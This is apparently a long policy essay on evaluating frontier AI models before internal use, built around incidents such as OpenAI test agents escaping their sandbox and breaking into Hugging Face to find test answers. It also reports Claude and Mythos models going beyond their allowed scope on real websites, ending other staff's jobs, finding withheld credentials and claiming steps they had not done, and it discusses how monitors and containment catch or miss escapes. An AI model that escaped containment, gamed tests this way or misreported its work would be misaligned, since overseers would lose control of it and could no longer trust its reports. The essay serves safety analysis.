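The Hugging Face incident, which contributed to OpenAI's training pause that summer, began as a routine test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well two models could attack computers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, checks whether a model can develop a working attack on a software flaw. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

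The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out long tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI's containment relied on agents being unable to get online without a direct internet connection. But some tasks required extra software, which OpenAI let agents fetch through a shared internal service that could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke into its systems to look for them.

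By July 13, agents had run their own code on 41 components of Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one of those components to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI had not asked for any of this. It attributes the attack to reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Agents had improvised a message board on the shared service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join in as their tasks got harder and as they used more computation on reasoning.

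The incident is poor evidence about scale-driven jumps, because the difference between the two models seems to have come largely from post-training. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents. There is good evidence here, though, that an ability can do harm before testers have finished measuring it. A rule that required tests only before release would never have applied to the research model.

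### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team saw message-board activity and some forbidden internet access at about this time |
| June 27 | Probed the research network, which set off an alert | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
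| July 4 and 5 | Overloaded the shared service, over which they already had administrator-level control | Took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8 to 13 | Got out again through a different flaw and compromised parts of Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19 and 20 | Gained further control of OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Stopped the test and informed Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack on July 16 |

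The test ended 55 days after the first successful escape. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the message board meant.

In early July, responders mostly repaired the service, but they could also have treated the damage as a test result. An agent that takes control of its own test environment has demonstrated an ability, even though nobody set a task for it and no score records it. If somebody had reported this to the people judging the models' abilities, those people would have had good reason to keep the test closed until the containment was rebuilt.

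Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Their analysis is therefore little help in checking OpenAI's account of the warnings missed in May and June. That account is easier to believe because it embarrasses OpenAI, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is complete.

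OpenAI also tested whether its usual safeguards, the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, would have helped. In some experiments, they reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means the danger was greatest inside the company, where OpenAI had deliberately removed those protections.

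### The Astra case

Tests of Astra raised alarm before anyone reported harm from that model. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, although a different research model from the same family was involved in the July 19 activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI provisionally concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day.

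Besides pausing some internal work on Astra, OpenAI told the US government it planned to delay the model's release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold, and that safety and alignment work would move into the new environments first. On August 28, it restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had paused. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model to the public that autumn as GPT-6 Astra and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

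Between the provisional finding and the final one, OpenAI had to replace one of its tests. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new version from 20 serious, more recently publicized flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Chrome. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws.

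Contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer can reasonably act on a suspect score while it prepares a cleaner test. The cleaner test's 20 tasks give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A model that solved 15 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. A small set can still show that an ability exists, and here the two new flaws were stronger evidence than any percentage. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, which is closer to the definition of Critical, and Astra broke through the defences of both.

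OpenAI therefore found the ability through testing before release, in time to restrict access to it, but after internal use had begun. It had to pause work already using Astra, and it has not said when in training the model first became this capable. The Critical finding also did not determine whether training continued. The large run, for future versions of Astra, resumed four days before OpenAI announced the designation, once the company had put new security and safety requirements in place.

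In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection have to deal with the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also built decoys based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but these were simulations, and a model might behave better if it recognises a decoy.

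### Ability, containment and behaviour

A model may do harm during testing because it has become dangerously capable, because the test environment was badly sealed, or because the model used an ordinary ability in a way it should not have. People tend to conclude that the model has become dangerously capable. The cause matters when planning tests, because a better test of ability will help only with the first problem.

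In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber tests that an outside partner had built. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Poor containment was a large part of the cause. Claude's behaviour is harder to judge, because an agent that believes those instructions may attack a real system while trying to do the assigned task.

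In one test, AISI, the UK institute, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The cyber safeguards were also off, so little besides the model's own restraint could have prevented this.

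A set of milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cyber incidents, but it withheld details that outsiders would need to check that judgement.

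Nothing in those descriptions points to a new ability. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a message claiming that it might have information about a homicide. Haiku 4.5 was an older, smaller model, and filling in a web form is an ordinary task for a model with a browser. The model misbehaved, and the message reached a real police department because the model was connected to the live internet. Giving it a copy of the website would have prevented this, but a more thorough search for dangerous abilities would not have.

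The Hugging Face incident involved all three problems. The agents were more skilled than OpenAI's containment was built to handle, the shared service gave them a way out, and they used it to cheat. OpenAI's review of the research model's training found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one run, sometimes earning rewards for it. Testers could have measured that change in behaviour on snapshots, separately from skill.

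It can take a long time to learn that a test has done harm. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. However, this search relied on AI reviewers, which can make mistakes. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, a policy think tank, calling the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable".

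### Containing an ability before measuring it

A sandbox has to be strong enough to contain a model before testers know how capable the model is. In other cases, good tests of the finished model can make up for a poor forecast, but here they come too late. OpenAI based its controls on its understanding of the threat at the time, which was in effect a forecast, and that forecast was too low.

One safeguard is to assume that the model already has the ability under test. If testers want to know whether a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, they should use a sandbox that could contain a model with that ability. OpenAI now does something close to this by applying its strictest controls to Astra, to models built for cyber work and to all other cyber-related jobs, whatever the latest scores are. It also designs the controls so that one compromised job or service does not by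 itself open a path to the internet. This matters because the model might be even more capable than testers assumed.

Testers can also increase the exposure in stages. They might start with no network, few tools and a short time limit, and give the model more only after reading what it did. The early runs will underestimate the model's ability because they elicit it poorly, so a low score at that stage is weak evidence of what the finished model can do. But they may show whether the model is trying to get out while it has less opportunity to succeed. Testers should also remove impossible tasks, or at least watch them more closely, because many of the message-board discussions were about tasks that no model had solved.

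OpenAI says its new standards have been very costly and have delayed its research. A tighter sandbox can also make tests worse, because some abilities depend on the live web, such as researching a person or adapting to a site that changes. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Testers who cannot build a convincing copy of the web will have to leave out the tasks that need it, which creates a coverage gap, or run them under close supervision. The choice is easier for attack skills, because a simulated network can replace most of what a real one would provide.

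### Testing before staff use the model

A developer can also require tests before wide internal use, as Anthropic did with a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. Such a review can't be as thorough as the tests before release, but it only has to determine whether staff can safely give the model the access they have in mind. Letting twenty researchers chat with a model is much less risky than letting it edit the company's code overnight with nobody watching, so a model that has passed testing for chat should be tested again before it gets that access.

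Tests have to match the conditions of internal use. Gioino reports Chan's warning that models inside AI companies may not have had much safety testing, and that evaluations published before a release may not represent the settings in which the companies have used them. If a developer finds that a model behaves well with all its product safeguards on, then lets researchers use it with the safeguards off, the result applies to customers but is weak evidence of how the model will behave for staff. It is also a mistake to test only for abilities that outsiders might misuse and never check how the model behaves with an employee's passwords.

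Testing a new model first delays the staff who would learn most about it by using it. They notice odd behaviour that no test covers, and a developer that kept them away until every test was complete would lose those observations. A short first round of tests followed by limited, monitored use seems a sensible compromise, provided the developer is willing to withdraw access. OpenAI's responders could have withdrawn access in June but did not.

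### Monitoring and its price

Monitoring can catch what containment and early tests miss. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Detectors that need little compute check each token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

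OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). The proportion varies a lot between jobs. At 20%, a developer with a fixed supply of computers would have to cut the monitored work by about a sixth to make room for the monitoring. That is a large cut, but OpenAI's pauses stopped some work altogether for weeks.

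Developers should rehearse the shutdown as well as the alarm, because an alert is useful only if something then stops the model. On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its new protections in August. Monitoring flagged it in 15 minutes, well within the company's target. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. The July agents had needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a delay of two and a half hours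 could matter a great deal in a more damaging attack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector intended to remove the delay. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends a legitimate test. Escape attempts may also get harder to detect. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. If so, monitors that rely on reading a model's reasoning would miss more attempts.

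### Disclosure and a compulsory wait

People outside a company usually cannot see how it uses an unreleased model. As described earlier, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model within 30 days. This rule covers risks from serious misalignment and from the automation of research. Anthropic says its regular Risk Reports will cover at least any internal models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must also discuss whether decisions made since the last report to start using these models internally still seem reasonable.

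The 30 days start only when the company makes its own determination, so they may never start for a model that nobody has tested properly. The minimum criterion would also miss a prototype used by only a small number of people, like OpenAI's research model, unless somebody had already recognised the risk. Disclosure after the fact helps outsiders hold a company to account and lets other developers learn from its mistakes, but it does not require a test before the first use.

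This gap will matter more if companies use their best models only internally. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies have debated whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Most evaluate-then-deploy rules require a decision at release, so they would never require one for a model that a company kept internal.

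In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply whether or not the model was released. He would combine it with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would take up between a third and a half of the time between models. A company would find that delay very hard to accept alone, which is a good reason to put it in law.

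The waiting period would give testers time to look for unexpected abilities before a model could influence its successor. That influence would be the hardest effect of a late discovery to undo. The wait would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because those agents were taking a test, and the waiting period is meant for testing. The rule would also apply only after somebody had decided that a model was "much stronger", so testers would still have to take the first measurements early, in a sandbox built for a model that might be stronger than anyone expected.

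## Choosing tasks that would reveal an unexpected ability

People can test the finished model on time and still miss an ability because none of their tasks required it. They may have written no task for it, or their closest task may be too short, too easy or too unlike real use to show what the model can do.

Hacking tests illustrate the problem with short tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave such challenges to Claude Mythos Preview, and it succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level. Even expert challenges measure skills in isolation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. A model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time will finish all ten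 about 35% of the time if any failure ends the attempt, and about 90% of the time if it can notice each failure and try once more. A test of single steps cannot distinguish these two cases.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer shows which is stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, on each of ten attempts. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that frontier models in general were becoming too capable for such benchmarks to measure. A perfect score proves that a model can do those tasks but doesn't show how much more it could do.

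Saturation is most harmful in tests meant to rule out a danger. Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out a large speed-up of AI research, but Mythos Preview did too well on them for that. The company relied mainly on its experience of using the model in daily work. It also surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic acknowledges that its conclusions increasingly depend on such judgements.

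Tests can also differ from real use in ways that change the result. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, testers can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but real problems do not come from a standard set. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined activity inside Mythos Preview and found evidence in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

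### From threat models to tasks

A threat model describes how a particular kind of person, or the AI model itself, could cause serious harm. Shah and colleagues start by working out who the attackers might be and what the AI would contribute. They then build tasks to represent the abilities involved and set a score at which misuse becomes plausible.

Criminals with little training who want to lock a hospital's records for ransom have to get into the network, reach the right servers and disable the backups. Testers can work out which of these steps the criminals could not manage alone, write tasks for those, and add at least one task that covers the whole attack. Listing the steps this way makes it easy to see if one of them still needs a task.

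Testers who work only from a list of threats can miss dangers that nobody thought to list. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy for risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company still withheld the model from general release, which the policy did not require, largely because the model was skilled at attacking computers. A team that had tested only for the dangers in that assessment might well have released the model.

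### Searching without a particular ability in mind

Testers also need tasks that don't come from a threat model. An easy way to start is to run the new model and its predecessor on several hundred varied tasks and look for the largest gains on individual tasks. A rise from 5% to 60% on one obscure task is a reason to write twenty more like it, even if the average score has barely changed. Specialists from different fields can then spend a few days testing the model without a fixed list of questions.

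In computer security, testers can have the model do much of the searching. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for unreported flaws in real software. The testers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, then gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, starting with those most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked whether each report was real and interesting. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

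This method also avoids contamination, since the model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. It works well partly because a software tool can confirm that a program has crashed. A biologist who receives a thousand proposed experiments has no such tool, so a search in biology will have to be smaller or rely much more on expert judgement.

Testers should record what the model did as well as whether it passed. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text in 226 tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. Testers who counted only those 157 would have recorded the other 69 break-ins as failures.

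### Longer tasks and outside testers

AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. If 3 in 10 is its true success rate, a tester who had time for only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing only failures drops to about 3%.

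Long tasks can still be unrealistic. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching them. AISI therefore learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. Testers can avoid this by adding a version of the task that starts the model past the obstacle.

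Outside testers help most when they choose their own tasks, because they are less likely to share the developer's blind spots. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack a developer's safeguards from those who build them. They suggest using either an independent team inside the company or external partners.

Two teams working independently can estimate how many tasks both have missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If one team lists 40 relevant tasks, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they have listed 46, so about 4 are missing. If only 10 tasks appear on both lists, the estimated total is 120, and they have found half. People with similar training tend to think of the same tasks, which makes the estimate of what is missing too low. A large overlap is therefore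 only mildly reassuring, though a small one is still a clear warning that many tasks are missing.

### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Further testing showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a small set of partners, for defensive security work. It later released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the model was so capable.

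Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic traces its faster overall progress to specific research advances, so better methods may have contributed as much as scale. Whatever the cause, training produced a large new ability that nobody had aimed for, and testers found it before general release, as the four-step argument predicts for a suitable test.

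The size of the jump depended heavily on the task. On CyberGym, where a model reproduces known flaws from a description, the score rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview, which looks like steady progress. But when the task was to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Testers who had relied on CyberGym would have seen a better model but little reason to withhold it.

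Even the Firefox test, with 250 trials starting from 50 categories of crash, covered less than its size suggested, because almost every successful run used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better without the two bugs, so the original test had understated what it could do. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had identified the two bugs as promising but could not finish the attacks, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly once they were gone.

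According to Cheng and colleagues, no public benchmark for writing attacks was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. By late May, academic researchers had produced two that were hard enough. One was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Mythos Preview was able to run any code it chose on 21 of them, while no other model did so on any of them in the standard setup. ExploitBench did not stay hard for long, and Astra got a perfect score on it that summer.

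### What the 24-hour review missed

The review assessed whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems once staff connected it to their coding tools. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They used an automated tool to look for bad behaviour in simulated conversations and replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive encryption keys. The team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, though it noticed that the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not.

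A few dozen significant incidents followed during internal use. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation on a shared server, it ended all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In other cases, it searched the memory of running programs and found login details that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. It also posted an employee's code-related material on a public web page against their wishes. The most severe incidents all involved earlier versions, and Anthropic changed later training to discourage such behaviour.

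Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the most concerning behaviours in this period came from complex internal work, not from the company's test suite. It gives several reasons why the review missed them. The company's automated tool cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and the team tested the model too little on the long agentic tasks that worried them most. The worst behaviours were rare. Only a small group had access to the model, and they gave it a narrower range of tasks than the whole company later would. Reviewers also had little time, which encouraged them to focus on the most blatant failures.

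Several of these weaknesses come from keeping the review quick and safe. A month-long review by hundreds of people would have found more but been hard to distinguish from the internal use it was supposed to precede. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with practice runs on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use. The replayed requests may also need attention, because staff made them before they had Mythos Preview and later gave it broader access and supervised it less often.

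The review missed more than an ability, since stopping jobs on a shared server takes little skill. Early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they made possible. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in greater danger by taking them on harder climbs.

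If a new model acts recklessly half as often but does ten times the damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great. Separate tests of the model's inclinations and skills would miss this increase, because the first would show an improvement and the second would show only that the model is capable. Testers have to test both at once by giving the model realistic tools, a difficult job and an obstacle that it is not supposed to get around.

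### How many sessions a rare event takes

A single clear success proves that a model has an ability. Rare misconduct is harder to find, because a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions will behave well throughout most samples that testers have time to collect. If each session has an independent chance p of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

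| Test sessions | Chance of seeing at least one case, if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Testers need about 3/p sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior that occurs at rate p. If they see no cases in n sessions, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For example, 1,000 sessions with no cases are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million sessions of real use.

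Running 30,000 four-hour sessions would take 120,000 hours, so they would fit into a 24-hour review only if 5,000 ran at once. Reviewers also have to notice the event when it happens. If they catch 70% of cases, they need about 43,000 sessions for the same 95% chance.

Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses. Clear cover-ups by earlier versions appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, testers would need to run about 3 million sessions to be fairly sure of seeing one.

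Testers can find a rare behaviour in far fewer sessions if they know what triggers it. Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that its task required, or when a bug or outage blocked its work. Suppose one session in a hundred contains such an obstacle, and the model misbehaves in 1% of those sessions and in no others. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000, but testers who run 300 sessions that all contain an obstacle have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They then have to adjust for how common the obstacle is, or they will greatly overstate the rate in ordinary use.

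Statistical methods can also help estimate rare behaviours from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each query will produce an unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest probabilities observed grow predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites newer methods for estimating rare outcomes and contrasts them with red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that provoke a failure. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how often users will encounter it.

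A forecast of this kind works only if testers have decided which behaviour to count. Another weakness of the simple formula is that it treats sessions as independent. Testers learn much less from 30,000 variations on one scenario than from 30,000 sessions drawn from real work, just as Anthropic learned mostly about two bugs from 250 Firefox trials.

### Watching limited use

Limited, monitored use after the planned tests exposes the model to tasks that testers did not think of, with no artificial test for it to detect. For this reason, Anthropic treats monitored internal use as a key source of evidence. It adds that everyday work may be less varied and less hostile than deliberate tests, so it may not bring out behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations. The amount of use also matters, since a small trial with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of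 this kind, while wide internal use produced dozens.

Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic's automated system picked out the most concerning cases for researchers, who reviewed about 50 a week. Its first stage flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focused on more serious kinds of risk. A developer should therefore make it easy for staff to report odd behaviour, and start models on work whose effects the developer can undo.

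### The objection that coverage is always incomplete

Every set of tests for a general-purpose model has coverage gaps, so a critic can fairly object that saying testers chose the wrong tasks explains very little about a surprise. Barnett and Thiergart add that models learn so differently from humans that human experts may not know which abilities to look for. Their example is a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that people would miss.

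Coverage gaps and elicitation gaps take different kinds of work to close. Testers can close a coverage gap with techniques they already have once somebody thinks of the missing task. Researchers produced harder tests of models' ability to write attacks within about six weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, and Anthropic ran the model on ExploitGym using Claude Code, a tool it already had. An elicitation gap can remain even when everyone knows the task. The original testers of GPT-4 Turbo had already given it buffer overflow problems, but they lacked Project Naptime's scaffolding.

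This reply is much weaker when nobody has thought of the task. Testers can't use a task they haven't imagined any more than a technique that hasn't been invented, even if existing tools would have been enough. Distinguishing missing tasks from missing techniques still helps with planning, because testers can search for tasks without knowing what they will find. Whether the search succeeds depends largely on how close the missing task is to something people already do.

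Abilities close to ordinary work are the easiest to find this way. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. Many curious users might have made the same request, so a broad group of early users would probably have found the ability even if no tester had tested for it.

Behaviour that depends on an unusual combination of circumstances is harder to find. In one exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put bugs into code only when it had already worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit did not detect this. Anthropic notes that its current internal use would not have triggered the behaviour, though a new tool might. Its monitoring recognised the behaviour when it occurred, which suggests a developer should keep monitoring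 whenever it changes how staff use a model.

The reply helps testers least with abilities that no human has, because there may be no expert to write the task and nobody may recognise a success. An unusually large rise in general scores is still a useful warning. A model that has improved at nearly everything testers measure has probably also improved at things they do not measure, although the rise does not show which ones. Anthropic responded to such a warning when it added the 24-hour review.

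## Preventing tests from being skipped or cut short

A developer can choose its test tasks well and still release a model before anyone has finished running them. People outside the company usually suspect this when a model comes out without a safety report, but the report could be missing for several reasons.

| What happened | What the developer knew at release | What outsiders see |
| --- | --- | --- |
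| Nobody tested the model | Nothing measured | No report |
| Testers had too little time | Scores that are probably too low, with some tasks left out | A report, often without the dates of testing |
| The developer tested the model but published late | Everything the tests found | No report at first, then one weeks later |
| The developer waived the tests because the model resembled an earlier one | A prediction based on the other model's results | No report, or a pointer to the other model's report |

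When a developer reports test results late, outsiders lose the chance to object before the model is in use, but the release decision is no weaker, because the people who made it already had the results. A developer that chooses to waive tests usually does so because of what it believes the model can do. If the model has an ability that nobody predicted, that belief is wrong, and the developer has cancelled the tests that would have corrected it.

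### Missing and late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short summary of the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Before then, Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. If Google had done the testing, only the report was late. But the public could already use the model, so calling the release experimental did not protect anyone.

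OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). That explains why there was no report, but not how thoroughly OpenAI tested the model. It is also a weak reason to test less, because a model that is behind the frontier overall can still be ahead in the one ability that matters for safety. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming.

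In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, but the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only the first. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a colleague (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work. They had noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The score was much higher than they expected, and they could find no published safety results to compare it with.

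Readers then pointed out that the Pro versions are probably the same models with more computing time. The two researchers corrected their post and acknowledge that OpenAI may have run tests it did not publish. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had explained why it did not repeat most of the tests for an earlier Pro version. That version used the same model but worked on a problem along several paths in parallel, so OpenAI treated the ordinary model's results as a good guide. It made an exception for biology, because the ordinary model was already close to the High level there.

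This is a waiver even though the weights are the same, because it assumes the extra computing time changes little. Suppose the ordinary model succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of attempts. A system that made ten independent attempts and always recognised a success would complete the task 65% of the time. Real systems gain less, since their attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and they may pick the wrong answer. But a score of 10% for the ordinary model does not show that the Pro version is near 10%.

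OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes testing GPT-5.5 Pro separately wherever the company judges that the extra computing time could materially change the risk. This rule is reasonable, particularly if a score near a threshold is enough to require the extra tests, but it relies on someone correctly guessing which abilities will benefit from more computing time. Mahajan and a colleague quote Miles Brundage on the earlier o3-pro. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar, it should have said so.

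### When testers get too little time

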